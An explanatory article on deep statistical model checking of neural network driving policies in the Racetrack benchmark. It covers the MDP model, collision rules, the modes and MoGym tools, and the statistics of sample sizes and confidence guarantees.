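# Deep statistical model checking of neural network policies on the Racetrack benchmark

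## The Racetrack game as a Markov decision process

Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) is a method for estimating how a trained neural network behaves when it makes the decisions in a task that also involves chance. An analyst models the task formally, lets the network make every choice, simulates many runs and counts how many succeed. Timo Gros, Holger Hermanns, Jörg Hoffmann, Michaela Klauck and Marcel Steinmetz, five computer scientists at Saarland University in Germany, introduced the method in 2020. They tested it on Racetrack, a game in which a car has to cross a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall. The road is slippery, so the controls sometimes have no effect.

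The aim is to determine how likely the car is to crash from each possible starting cell when a neural network drives it. This probability depends on the exact rules of the game, so they need to be described carefully. Even a small change, such as in what counts as touching a wall, can alter the result.

### From squared paper to benchmark

Racetrack began as a pencil-and-paper game for two or more players. On a track drawn on squared paper, each player in turn either repeats their car's previous move or picks one of the eight grid points around the place where that move would have ended. The car therefore has something like inertia. It takes several turns to speed up or slow down, and a player who brakes too late before a bend leaves the track. The game's origins are unknown. It reached a wide audience in January 1973 through Martin Gardner's Mathematical Games column in *Scientific American*,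 titled "Sim, Chomp and Race Track". Gardner had learned the game from the computer scientist Jürg Nievergelt, who had picked it up on a trip to Switzerland.

AI researchers later adopted a single-car version. Barto, Bradtke and Singh (1995), in *Learning to Act Using Real-Time Dynamic Programming*, used it to test a planning method that improves its estimates only for situations that come up in simulated runs, and the Saarland group still uses their maps. Racetrack suits that kind of method well because a car under optimal control reaches only a small share of the possible states. On one small track, a car can reach 9,115 combinations of position and velocity from the start line, but only about 599 of them under optimal control.

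In the reinforcement learning version of the game, a car that hit the boundary went back to the start line and tried again, so a crash only delayed it. Nearly any minimally competent driver would finish eventually, which made the probability of finishing a very poor measure of driving skill. In the Saarland model a crash ends the run, so the same probability is a fair summary of how well the car copes with the track.

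### Choices, chance and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of a task in which an agent chooses actions and the outcomes depend partly on chance. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the 2020 paper, defines an MDP as a tuple M = ⟨S, A, T, s₀⟩, where S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, T is the transition function and s₀ is the state in which every run begins. T maps a state s and an action a to a probability distribution over next states, so T(s, a)(s′) is the probability of landing in s′ after choosing a in s. The process is called "Markov" because this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car reached that state.

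T may be undefined for some state-action pairs, which means the action is impossible in that state, but every state must have at least one possible action. In Racetrack, a moving car always has the same actions available, so this matters more for other models.

An MDP leaves the choice of actions open, which verification researchers call nondeterminism. A policy, which they also call a scheduler, specifies which actions to take. In general, a policy is a function σ : S⁺ → A, where S⁺ is the set of all finite, non-empty sequences of states. It maps each history of states to an action that is possible in the latest state. A policy is memoryless if the action depends only on the latest state, meaning that σ(w) = σ(w′) whenever the histories w and w′ end in the same state. It can then be written as σ : S → A.

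Whether memory helps a policy depends on the objective. Some memoryless policy always achieves the highest possible probability of eventually reaching the goal line. To maximize the probability of reaching it within 20 steps, a policy may need to keep track of the number of steps taken, because the right amount of risk in a given state depends on how many steps remain.

Fixing a policy for an MDP removes the choice of actions and leaves a Markov chain C = ⟨S, T, s₀⟩. Its transition function T : S → D(S) maps each state to a distribution in D(S), the set of probability distributions over S. Under a memoryless policy σ, the chain's distribution for state s is the MDP's distribution T(s, σ(s)). A policy with memory also gives a Markov chain, but its states are whole histories, of which there are infinitely many. The chain has a single crash probability from each starting state, whereas in the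 MDP this probability depends on the policy and can range from the minimum to the maximum over all policies. DSMC uses a neural network as the memoryless policy.

### Position, velocity and a slippery road

A Racetrack state consists of the car's grid cell (x, y) and its velocity (dx, dy) in cells per step. The state must include velocity because a car heading into an adjacent wall at speed 4 is much more likely to crash than a car standing still in the same cell.

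An action is an acceleration (ax, ay). Each component is −1, 0 or 1, which makes nine actions. In the rules that Gros, Hermanns and colleagues set out in *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model appearing in "Deep Statistical Model Checking"*, a technical supplement to the 2020 paper, the car first changes its velocity and then moves by the new one:

d′x = dx + ax and d′y = dy + ay

x′ = x + d′x and y′ = y + d′y

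Noise represents the slippery road. With a fixed probability, called the noise level, the acceleration has no effect, and the car keeps its velocity (dx, dy) and moves by that amount. Either both components of the acceleration take effect or neither does. Most of the DSMC experiments use a noise level of 20%. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020), which compares ways of training policies for the same game, uses 10%.

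Each action has at most two outcomes, because the acceleration either takes effect or fails and leaves the velocity unchanged. The acceleration (0, 0) has only one outcome, since the velocity stays the same either way. Noise cannot make a stationary car crash, because the car stays where it is if its acceleration fails. It can cause a crash when a moving car needs to change its velocity to avoid a wall and the acceleration fails.

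A run can end at the goal or in a crash. It can also go on forever, if the car never leaves its cell or keeps driving in circles. A policy's goal probability and crash probability therefore need not add up to 1.

### Which cells a move touches

A fast car moves several cells in one step, and there may be a wall between its old and new positions. The model therefore represents the straight line from the old position to the new one as a list of cells. The car has crashed if it has left the grid or if the list contains a wall cell, and it has reached the goal if the list contains a goal cell.

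The supplement gives five cases. If the new velocity is (0, 0), the list holds only the current cell. If the car moves purely horizontally or purely vertically, which are the next two cases, the list holds every cell on the way. The last two cover slanted moves. There the model steps one cell at a time along the axis with the larger speed and rounds the other coordinate to the nearest whole number. For a move at least as wide as it is high, the i-th cell after the start is

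(x + i·σx, round(y + i·my)), for i from 1 to |d′x|,

where σx is 1 or −1 according to direction and my = d′y / |d′x| is the slope. For steeper moves the two coordinates swap roles.

This differs from the older rule, which Gros, Höller and colleagues trace to *Labeled RTDP*, a 2003 planning paper by Bonet and Geffner. Both rules space n points evenly along the line, but the older one always took n from the horizontal speed, while the new one takes the larger of the two speeds, n = max(|d′x|, |d′y|). The older rule could therefore miss walls on steep moves but not on mostly horizontal ones, and Gros and colleagues call its results counterintuitive. For example, a car at (5, 3) with new velocity (1, 3) ends at (6, 6). With n = 1, the list contains only the start and end, so the car could pass through a wall in the two rows between. With n = 3, the list also includes (5, 4) and (6, 5), so a wall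 in either cell counts.

The new rule is still an approximation. Consecutive cells in a list can be diagonal neighbours, such as (6, 3) and (7, 4). The list then omits (7, 3) and (6, 4), so a car can pass between two wall cells that meet only at a corner.

In an example of one full step with 20% noise, the car is at (5, 3) with velocity (3, 0), and the driver chooses the acceleration (0, 1).

- With probability 0.8 the acceleration works. The new velocity is (3, 1), the slope is 1/3, and the car passes (6, 3) and (7, 4) on its way to (8, 4).
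- With probability 0.2 it fails. The velocity stays (3, 0), and the car passes (6, 3) and (7, 3) on its way to (8, 3).

If (8, 3) is a wall and the other cells are free, this step ends in a crash with probability 0.2. If the wall were at (6, 3) instead, the car would certainly crash, because both lists contain that cell.

No other acceleration would have been safer in this state. Whichever one the driver picks, it can fail, which leaves the velocity at (3, 0) and puts the car into the wall at (8, 3), so all nine actions carry a risk of at least 0.2. If the driver made a mistake, it happened at least one step earlier, when the car built up speed 3 in that direction. A bad policy can still pick the best available action at the moment of the crash, which is the main reason for studying whole runs rather than single decisions.

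### The model file and the maps

The Saarland group wrote all this in JANI, a file format for formal models that several model checkers can read. A JANI model is a network of automata, simple machines that move along edges between a few control points and update variables as they go. The Racetrack model has two automata.

The vehicle automaton stores the state in four bounded integers for position and velocity and two Boolean variables that record whether the car has crashed or reached the goal. Its initial control point has nine outgoing edges, one per acceleration. Taking an edge updates the velocity and passes the start and end coordinates of the move to the collision automaton, which looks up each cell on the move's path in an array that stores the track and returns "valid", "crash" or "goal". After "valid", the vehicle automaton returns to its initial control point for the next step.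 After "crash" or "goal", it enters a control point it cannot leave. The files for different tracks differ only in the array, so a new map can be added without changing the rest of the model.

Papers differ in how they treat a car that crosses the goal line at speed and lands beyond the edge of the map, which can affect comparisons of their results. According to the supplement, the collision automaton first checks whether the move ends inside the grid and only then goes through the cells, so, taken literally, this car has crashed. Gros, Höller and colleagues instead count whichever event comes first along the path, so a car that has reached the goal can no longer crash. Some tracks have their goal cells right at the edge of the grid, so a driver who learned to race across the line under the second rule could look worse than expected under the first.

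The experiments use three maps from Barto and colleagues, called Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring. Each is a rectangular grid with marked start cells, goal cells and walls, and Barto-big measures 30 by 33 cells. Users can generate further models with the scripts on the group's web page, *Racetrack Variants*, choosing the noise level, start point and definition of a collision.

Racetrack is a very simplified model of driving, and Gros and colleagues list most of the simplifications themselves. There is only one car, and it needs no sensors because its exact position and speed are known. There are no speed limits or other traffic rules, fuel is free, the weather and road surface never change, and space and time are divided into coarse steps. In *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions*, Baier, Christakis and colleagues divide automated driving into perceiving the surroundings,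 predicting what others will do, and deciding how to move. Racetrack covers only the last of these, in a world that the driver sees completely from above.

The researchers defend the game's simplicity by comparing it to laboratory conditions. The plan is to start from a simple model that everybody can analyse, then remove the simplifications one at a time. Some of this work had begun when they wrote. Extended versions of the game had tarmac, sand and ice, different engines, and fuel tanks of different sizes, and a separate lane-changing task was adding traffic and a driver with a limited field of view. The approach is reasonable, but a crash probability from the basic game applies to a real vehicle only to the extent that the game models real driving, and nobody involved suggests that it does so closely.

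### The best that any driver could do

A crash or goal probability is hard to judge without knowing what was possible. If a network reaches the goal in 80% of runs from some cell, it could be driving poorly on an easy stretch or perfectly on a hard one. Probabilistic model checking can distinguish these cases because it computes probabilities numerically over the whole state space, including the highest and lowest that any policy could achieve. The Saarland group does this with mcsta, the exhaustive model checker of the Modest Toolset, a software package for analysing models of this kind.

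The algorithm underneath mcsta is value iteration. It keeps one number V(s) for each state, beginning with 1 where the car has reached the goal and 0 everywhere else. Then it sweeps over the states in which the car is still driving and replaces each number by

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ T(s, a)(s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words: for each action, average the current numbers of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and keep the best average. After k sweeps, V(s) is the best possible probability of reaching the goal within k steps, so the numbers can only rise from sweep to sweep, and they approach the best goal probability with no limit on steps. For a small example, take a corridor one cell wide, 20% noise, and a car moving at speed 3 towards a wall four cells ahead. Suppose that a car that has come to rest can always get to the goal from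 there, so that standing still is worth 1. The car has to brake three times, covering two cells, then one, then none, and stops just short of the wall. A single failure anywhere puts it into the wall. Working backwards, the state before the last braking step is worth 0.8, the one before that 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the car's present state 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512. On a dry road the same car would be safe.

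Replacing the maximum with a minimum and counting crashes instead of goals gives the lowest achievable crash probability. For a car at rest, this is useless as a standard of comparison because it is always zero, since the driver can stay parked. The highest achievable goal probability is more informative, because comparing drivers against it also penalises one who avoids crashing by not moving.

Computing these exact answers requires the whole state space. Barto-big has 990 cells. If each component of the velocity could run from −5 to 5, every cell would have 121 possible velocities, and the table would have almost 120,000 entries, even though the track fits on a sheet of squared paper. Adding fuel or a second car multiplies the number again. Model checking researchers call this the state space explosion, and it can make the exact optimum infeasible to compute on large models.

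For a fixed memoryless policy σ, the formula no longer needs the maximum. Each sweep averages over the outcomes of the single action σ(s), and the values approach the probability of reaching the goal under σ. If the state space is small enough, an analyst can compare this probability with the optimum for the same cell. The difference is the part of the risk that a better policy could have removed.

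## Letting a neural network resolve the choices in the model

In *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) call the neural network a "determinizer" of the Markov decision process (MDP) because its decisions settle every open choice and leave a Markov chain. Ordinary statistical model checking (SMC) then estimates the probability of an event from simulated runs and states a bound on the error. Deep statistical model checking (DSMC), which the group describes as a straightforward variation on SMC, adds the connection between a formal model and a network trained elsewhere.

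The network only has to return an action when given a state, so the analyst does not need to know how it works inside. A certification authority could therefore test a network without knowing how the supplier trained it. However, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that DSMC needs a formal model of the task that a computer can execute, which someone has to write.

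### What the network computes

The Racetrack networks are small. Each takes 15 integers as input: four for the car's position and velocity, eight for the distance to the nearest wall in each of eight directions, two for the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal, and one for the sum of those two distances. The last eleven are computed from the position and the map, so they spare the network from computing the geometry itself but add no information beyond the state and the track.

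The input passes through two layers of 64 neurons each. Each of these neurons computes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output layer has nine neurons, one per acceleration, and the car uses the acceleration with the highest output. The network has 5,769 weights and biases, far fewer than the almost 120,000 entries of a full table for Barto-big.

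### From action oracle to Markov chain

Gros and colleagues call a function π : S → A an action oracle. It has the same form as a memoryless policy, but unlike a policy, it can pick an action that is impossible in the current state. For example, in a model of a lift with the actions "up", "down" and "open doors", "up" is impossible on the top floor, but a network with three outputs can still give it the highest value there.

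If A(s) is the set of actions that are possible in state s, then s is stalled under π when π(s) ∉ A(s). The transition function T has no entry for that combination, so a simulation could not continue. To deal with this, Gros and colleagues extend the MDP before the analysis. They add an action †, which is available everywhere, and a state ‡, to which † always leads. In ‡ the only available action is †, so a run that enters ‡ never leaves it. All other transitions keep their probabilities. The network's policy in the extended model is

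σ(s) = † if s = ‡ or s is stalled under π, and σ(s) = π(s) otherwise.

Fixing this policy gives the Markov chain induced by the oracle. From a state s that is not stalled, the next state follows the distribution T(s, π(s)). From a stalled state, the chain moves to ‡ and stays there.

A run that ends in ‡ neither reaches the goal nor crashes, so stalling lowers the goal probability without raising the crash probability. An analyst who counted only crashes could mistake a network that often stalls for one that drives carefully.

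An easy way to avoid stalling is to take the highest-ranked action that is possible. Gros and colleagues decided against this because they want to measure the network's quality, and proposing impossible actions is a defect that this fix would hide. Training a network so that it can never propose an impossible action is difficult. Even for a simple linear classifier, the necessary constraints make training a non-convex optimization problem, where a training method can get stuck at a solution far from the best.

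Their choice makes sense for judging a network on its own. But if the finished product will include a filter that discards impossible actions, the test should cover the network and filter together, because the bare network's stalls would make the product look worse than it is. The definition also covers this case, since an oracle may be any function from states to actions, including a network followed by a filter.

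A Racetrack driver cannot stall. All nine accelerations are available whenever the driver has to choose, and each corresponds to exactly one of the network's nine outputs, so the network always picks an available action. After a crash or a goal, the run is over and the simulator needs no further decisions. Therefore, ‡ does not affect the Racetrack results, and the extra definitions matter only for other models.

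### One model, two drivers

A small example shows how much the chain depends on the policy. A car in a corridor one cell wide is at x = 1, moving at speed 1 towards a wall at x = 3, with 20% noise. An early driver brakes at once, while a late driver coasts for one step and brakes at x = 2. If the early driver's first attempt to brake fails, that driver tries again at x = 2. Both drivers stay parked once the car has stopped.

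| State | Early driver | Late driver |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, speed 1 | stops at x = 1 (0.8) or rolls to x = 2 (0.2) | rolls to x = 2 (1.0) |
| x = 2, speed 1 | stops at x = 2 (0.8) or hits the wall (0.2) | stops at x = 2 (0.8) or hits the wall (0.2) |

The early driver has two chances to brake and crashes only if both fail, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The late driver has one chance and crashes with probability 0.2. The model is the same for both and their chains differ only in what happens at x = 1, yet the late driver crashes five times as often. No policy can get below 0.04 from this starting state, and a driver who never brakes is certain to crash. From the MDP alone, the analyst can therefore conclude only that the crash probability lies between 0.04 and 1.

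### Why a random driver is no substitute

SMC tools accepted models with open choices long before DSMC, but many settled the choices at random. Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues (2020) note in *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events* that two widely used tools, PRISM and UPPAAL SMC, do this without the user specifying a policy, and that the results are only guaranteed to lie between the minimum and the maximum over all policies.

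In the corridor, that guarantee is almost useless. Six of the nine accelerations have a sideways component, so they send the car into a side wall if they take effect. Only one of the nine brakes without steering. From x = 1, a driver who picks uniformly at random has a probability of about 0.11 of stopping the car before it hits anything. Even after stopping, the car can still crash, because the driver keeps picking accelerations at random.

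The simulation would correctly estimate this random driver's crash probability, but nobody plans to use such a driver. The estimate would not show whether a trained network's crash probability is closer to 0.04 or to 1. It would also be a poor measure of the track's difficulty, because a random driver does badly even on easy stretches. Finally, it depends on how the modeller wrote the file. If the modeller added a duplicate edge for braking, the random driver would brake more often, even though the possible moves were the same.

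Choosing at random does no harm when the choice doesn't affect the result. For example, a model may leave open which of two independent components moves first, even though the order doesn't affect the property being checked. Researchers call such nondeterminism spurious. A published run log of *modes*, the statistical model checker of the Modest Toolset, records this as the reason for choosing uniformly at random on the planning benchmark zenotravel. In Racetrack, the choices are how to accelerate the car, and they affect whether it reaches the goal.

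Before DSMC, modes had two main settings for open choices. Uniform picks at random, and Strict stops the simulation at the first choice, which in Racetrack comes at the first step. The tool could also sample many policies to look for a good one. UPPAAL Stratego, a relative of UPPAAL SMC, came closer to DSMC. It learns a near-optimal policy and then evaluates it with SMC, whereas DSMC evaluates a policy that the user supplies.

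### The Oracle option in modes

Gros and colleagues added a setting called Oracle to modes. It changes a single step of the simulation. For an MDP, as Budde and colleagues describe it, modes repeats a short loop:

1. Check whether the current state already settles the outcome, and end the run if it does.
2. Look up the transitions available in the current state.
3. Select one of them.
4. Draw the next state at random from the probabilities of that transition, and return to step 1.

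With the Oracle setting, modes carries out step 3 by passing the current state to an external procedure, which returns an action. The random draw in step 4 comes afterwards, so the network's choice cannot depend on whether the acceleration will work. modes only has to keep the current state in memory, so a simulation's memory use does not grow with the number of states in the model.

The main practical obstacle was that modes is written in C#, while the standard tools for neural networks use languages such as Python. Training requires heavily optimized software, but using a finished network takes only a few thousand multiplications and additions per decision, so modes did not need to be connected to those tools. The group trained the networks with standard tools and exported the weights and biases to a file. The extended modes reads this file, rebuilds the network and evaluates it directly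 in C#.

This arrangement avoids calling another program at every step of every run. The analyst has to make sure that the rebuilt network receives its 15 inputs in the same order as during training, because a mix-up would appear in the results as bad driving. The group's project page, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, links to an archive with the extended tool, training scripts, trained networks and experiment logs, so other researchers can check such details.

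### MoGym: other models and other agents

The group built its first version for particular networks and purposes. Klauck, the group member who wrote the DSMC extension of modes, describes a more general toolbox in a doctoral thesis, *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (2022). The toolbox, called MoGym, works in principle with any MDP in the JANI format.

MoGym combines the extended modes with two additions to Momba, a Python library for formal models. The first, Momba Gym, turns a JANI model into a training environment. It uses the interface of OpenAI Gym, a standard way to connect reinforcement learning algorithms to training tasks, so existing algorithms can train on the model without changes. The second lets a Python program start a DSMC analysis. A user can also skip training and check an agent from elsewhere.

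Using one file for both training and model checking removes a source of error. Researchers usually write a training environment as simulation code. A separately written formal model may follow slightly different rules, much as the rules for cars that overshoot the goal line differ between the Racetrack papers.

The Python interface has two functions for checking agents. One of them, check_nn, takes a network from PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. It exports the network's layers to a file, and modes rebuilds them with TorchSharp, which gives C# programs access to the software underneath PyTorch. The layers must form a simple sequence, but they can have any size and any activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, should also work in principle, although Klauck reports no experiments with them.

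The other function, check_oracle, accepts any Python function that turns observations into decisions, such as a hand-written rule or a network with a filter for impossible actions. It is less efficient because the analysis has to run Python code for the decisions. In MoGym, networks have their own setting in modes, called NN, and Oracle now refers to an outside program that exchanges states and actions with modes over a socket.

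A JANI model can contain many automata, and MoGym assumes the agent controls exactly one of them. The user decides whether the agent's outputs refer to this automaton's edges by number or by label. Several automata may have to move together, so MoGym translates the agent's decision first into an edge of the controlled automaton and then into a transition of the whole model. Stalling can occur in these more general models. During training, Momba's *Generic Explorer* by default gives a reward of −100 for an invalid decision, the same as for reaching a bad state, to discourage such decisions.

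If choices remain that the agent does not control, MoGym resolves them uniformly at random and warns the user. Racetrack has no such choices, because the collision automaton only looks up cells and returns the result. A model with a second car could have them. Suppose the other driver may either brake or keep going, and the network crashes with probability 0.3 if the other driver brakes and 0.1 if not. MoGym would give about 0.2. This is correct if the other driver is equally likely to do either, but an authority interested in the worst case needs 0.3. The objection to random drivers therefore still applies to choices the agent does not control. To avoid the problem, users have to write the other driver's behaviour into the model.

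The Modest Toolset is not open source, and when Momba's developers wrote the documentation for MoGym, the official version did not yet include the DSMC extension, so users had to download a separate version. A later tool, *PyDSMC* (2025), applies SMC to neural agents through Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym. Gymnasium environments are ordinary simulation code, so the analyst may not need to write a formal model. Without a formal model, however, mcsta cannot compute the best result that any policy could achieve.

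### What the network can see

The construction assumes that the network receives the exact and complete state of the model. This suits classical controllers, which read the variables of the system they control, and the Racetrack networks, whose 15 inputs all follow from the state and the map. More generally, a function f can translate each state into the network's input format, so that the action in state s is π(f(s)). As long as f always gives the same output for the same state, the result is still a memoryless policy, and the rest of the construction does not change.

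For a driver that relies on a camera, f would have to turn a state into an image. But the same position and velocity can go with many different images, depending on the light, the weather and the dirt on the lens. The modeller could add these details to the state, or let f pick an image at random. In the second case, if P(o | s) is the probability of image o in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

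Σ P(o | s) · T(s, π(o))(s′),

where the sum runs over all images o. This is still a Markov chain, provided that the image depends only on the current state. Rain that lasts for several steps would have to be part of the state. The mathematics is therefore not the main difficulty. The estimate would only be as good as the model of the images, and a realistic one is hard to write. Gros and colleagues leave this kind of connection to future work.

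Klauck points out that some research on automated driving reduces the need for it. Separate networks first divide the camera picture into objects with their properties, and another part makes decisions from this shorter description, much as a Racetrack network does. DSMC could test the deciding part on its own, but the result would rest on the assumption that the description is correct. If the vision system sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian, the crash probability would not reflect this unless the modeller had included such errors.

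MoGym allows an agent to see only part of the state. By default, the agent receives only the model's global variables, but it can also receive the local variables of its own automaton, or all variables. Training and analysis have to use the same setting. The default can cause problems, because the agent can't see the car's velocity if the modeller stores it in a local variable.

In the corridor, a driver who cannot see the velocity must choose the same acceleration at x = 1 whether the car is moving or standing still. The acceleration that stops the moving car also makes the stationary car roll backwards, so this driver cannot stop there and stay parked. A network with a memory could work out the velocity from successive positions, but it would not be a memoryless policy, and the simulator would have to store the network's memory along with the state.

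Estimating how often such a driver crashes is no harder than before, because modes tracks the full state even if the network receives only part of it. Comparing the driver with the optimum is harder, because mcsta computes the optimum over policies that can use the whole state. A driver with a limited view may fall short of that optimum even if it makes the best possible use of the information it receives.

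## Estimating crash and goal probabilities from sample runs

DSMC estimates the goal and crash probabilities of a starting cell from sample runs. How many runs it needs and how reliable the estimates are are statistical questions that have little to do with neural networks.

### Two events that need not add up to one

Gros and colleagues state both events in a temporal logic, a notation for describing how a run unfolds. The crash probability is the probability that a run satisfies ◇crashed ("eventually crashed"), and the goal probability is the probability that it satisfies ¬crashed U goal ("not crashed until goal"), meaning it reaches the goal without crashing first.

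A car that parks forever or keeps circling satisfies neither formula, so crash probability alone can be misleading. Suppose one network reaches the goal in 70% of runs, crashes in 5% and stays parked in 25%, while another reaches the goal in 90% and crashes in 10%. The second network crashes twice as often but also reaches the goal far more often. Gros and colleagues therefore regard goal probability as the stronger measure. A goal probability of 0.9 guarantees a crash probability of at most 0.1, but a network with a crash probability of 0.1 may still rarely reach the goal.

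### The estimate and its guarantee

Run number i gets the value Xᵢ = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. After n independent runs, the estimate of the true probability p is the share of ones:

p̂ = (X₁ + … + Xₙ) / n

On average over many repetitions, p̂ equals p. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. The formula does not include the number of states in the model.

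The Racetrack studies use modes with the guarantee

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) < κ, where ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05.

The chance that the estimate is off by more than one percentage point is below 5%. The background section of the 2022 journal paper misprints this condition as P(|p̂ − p| < ε) > δ and calls 1 − δ the confidence, so at 95% confidence the estimate would only have to be within ε of p more than 5% of the time. The right-hand side should be 1 − δ. The paper's experiments section gives the condition correctly.

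The 5% describes the procedure over many repetitions. If an analyst repeated the whole analysis many times with fresh random numbers, fewer than one estimate in twenty would be more than 0.01 away from the true probability p. The 5% doesn't apply to any single result, because p is a fixed number and a finished estimate is either within 0.01 of it or not.

These estimates assume that the tool counts runs without bias, which takes care when several processors simulate at once. Runs that crash are often shorter than runs that reach the goal, so crashes tend to be reported first. If the tool counted results in order of arrival and then stopped, it would count too many crashes. It avoids this by selecting which processor's result to count next before that result is known, as Budde and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper on modes.

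### How many runs are enough

The simplest way to meet the guarantee is to fix n in advance with a bound that Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959 and Wassily Hoeffding later generalized. For any s > 0, the event p̂ − p ≥ ε is the same as the event that exp(s·n·(p̂ − p)) is at least exp(s·n·ε). By Markov's inequality, its probability is at most the expected value of the first expression divided by the second. Since the runs are independent, the expected value is a product of n equal factors, and each factor is at most exp(s²/8) because every Xᵢ lies between 0 and 1. This gives

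P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(n·s²/8 − s·n·ε),

and the best choice, s = 4ε, turns the right-hand side into exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for estimates that are too low. Together the two errors have a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²), which is no more than κ when

n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Another decimal digit of precision multiplies this number by 100, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases it only to 26,492.

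The Okamoto bound has to hold for every p, so for most values it requires more runs than necessary. The textbook alternative treats p̂ as normally distributed, which gives n ≈ 1.96²·p(1 − p)/ε². With ε = 0.01, that is about 9,604 runs at p = 0.5 but only about 380 at p = 0.99. However, the analyst does not know p beforehand and has to estimate the spread from the same runs.

modes got around this with an adaptive rule by Jianhua Chen and Xu, its default for estimating probabilities when Budde and colleagues described it. The tool keeps simulating as long as

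n < (2·ln(2/κ)/ε²) · (1/4 − (|p̂ − 1/2| − 2ε/3)²),

and it updates p̂ as the runs come in. The table gives the resulting numbers, rounded, for ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05.

| Probability, or observed share | Okamoto bound | Normal approximation | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,445 | 9,604 | 18,441 |
| 0.9 | 18,445 | 3,457 | 7,030 |
| 0.99 | 18,445 | 380 | 1,209 |
| 1 | 18,445 | 0 | 489 |

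At higher precision, the adaptive rule can require far fewer runs than the Okamoto bound. With ε = 0.001, Budde and colleagues needed about 5,000 runs instead of 1.84 million for a leader election protocol that almost always succeeds. For a benchmark with a probability near 0.5, the two methods needed the same number.

On a racetrack, the number of runs needed therefore varies from cell to cell. Few runs are needed for a cell right in front of the goal line, where nearly every run succeeds, or for a cell from which the network nearly always crashes. Cells from which the network succeeds about half the time need the most runs. The run counts that Gros and colleagues report vary across the map, which fits an adaptive rule rather than a fixed sample size.

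An authority may only want to know whether a network reaches the goal with a probability of at least 0.9, not the exact probability. For such questions, modes uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The analyst picks a margin around the threshold, say 0.01, and the test compares how well the runs so far fit p = 0.91 and p = 0.89. Each success is slight evidence for 0.91, and each failure is about nine times as much evidence for 0.89. The test stops when the evidence for one side is strong enough.

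The test can accept a bad network or reject a good one, and PRISM gives both errors the same probability for simplicity. With 5% for each, a network whose true goal probability is 0.99 passes after roughly 150 runs, and one at 0.5 fails after a few dozen. At exactly 0.91, the test takes about 1,200 runs on average. If the true probability lies inside the margin, the test can pass or fail the network, and modes does not report the case as undecided.

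### Whether the stated confidence is correct

A 95% confidence statement is reliable only if the method behind it is right at least 95% of the time, whatever the true probability is. Statisticians call this actual success rate the method's coverage. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns et al., 2024) calls a method sound if its coverage never falls below the stated confidence, and examines the default methods in existing tools. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of eight tools used a sound method for probabilities. When the user fixes the precision and the tool chooses the number of runs, as in the Racetrack studies, only two of ten did, and both used the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary.

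Most of the unsound methods rely on the normal approximation, which fails near 0 and 1, where a good network's crash and goal probabilities lie. For example, a network with a goal probability of 0.99 has a 2% chance of succeeding in all 380 runs from the table. The estimated spread is then zero, and the textbook interval contains only the value 1, which would mean that a crash is impossible. Across all possible samples of 380 runs, this interval contains the true value only about 89% of the time.

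Stopping rules can make confidence intervals even less reliable. Many tools compute an interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. But the interval is narrow when the sample happens to look one-sided, so the tool tends to stop when the estimate is too extreme. Even an interval that is sound for a fixed number of runs loses its guarantee under such a rule. In tests on 44 benchmark problems, the usual version of this rule covered the true value only 72% of the time in the worst case, against a stated 95%. Those tests estimated average rewards rather than probabilities, but the mechanism is the same.

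The adaptive rule in modes fared better than most. Its developers called it sound in 2020, but the 2024 paper makes a weaker claim. The rule achieved the stated confidence in every test, but nobody has proved that it always does so for p near 0.5, and for p further from 0.5 the proof covers errors in only one direction. The Racetrack estimates are therefore probably as accurate as stated, although their 95% confidence level rests partly on test results rather than proof.

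For probabilities, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes instead of a normal approximation. For 95% confidence, the interval contains every value of p under which a count at least as high as the observed one, and a count at least as low, would each have a probability of at least 2.5%. The interval is widest when half of the runs succeed, so a tool can calculate in advance how many runs are always enough. For ε = 0.01, this is 9,701 runs, slightly more than half of the Okamoto number.

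modes changed accordingly. Since version 3.1.281 it has used the Clopper–Pearson interval by default, with the number of runs computed beforehand. The new default is not cheaper everywhere. It takes 9,701 runs even in a cell where nearly all of them succeed, while the adaptive rule needed fewer whenever p̂ was above about 0.85 or below about 0.15. In return, the analyst gets a narrower interval than requested in those cells, about ±0.002 at p̂ = 0.99. A two-step method could recover some of the savings. It spends part of the permitted error on a rough first estimate, and then computes the number of runs for the worst case within that rough range.

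The average number of steps until a run ends is harder to estimate than a probability. A run can be arbitrarily long, so a few extremely long runs missing from the sample could make the true average much higher, and no method can rule this out from samples alone. By default, modes now reports only a lower bound for such averages. It sets the largest values in the sample to zero before averaging. With 18,445 runs at 95% confidence, these are the top 1% of values.

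### Runs that never finish

A simulator can't run forever to determine whether a car will eventually crash, so modes stops some runs that would never end. It stores one or more recent states (one by default) and ends the run if the model returns to one of them without a random step, because the same cycle would then repeat forever. This handles the final states after a goal or a crash. A parked car is harder to detect because each move passes through the collision automaton, so the model takes several steps to return to the same state. The check can't detect a circling car because every lap includes changes of direction that can fail at random.

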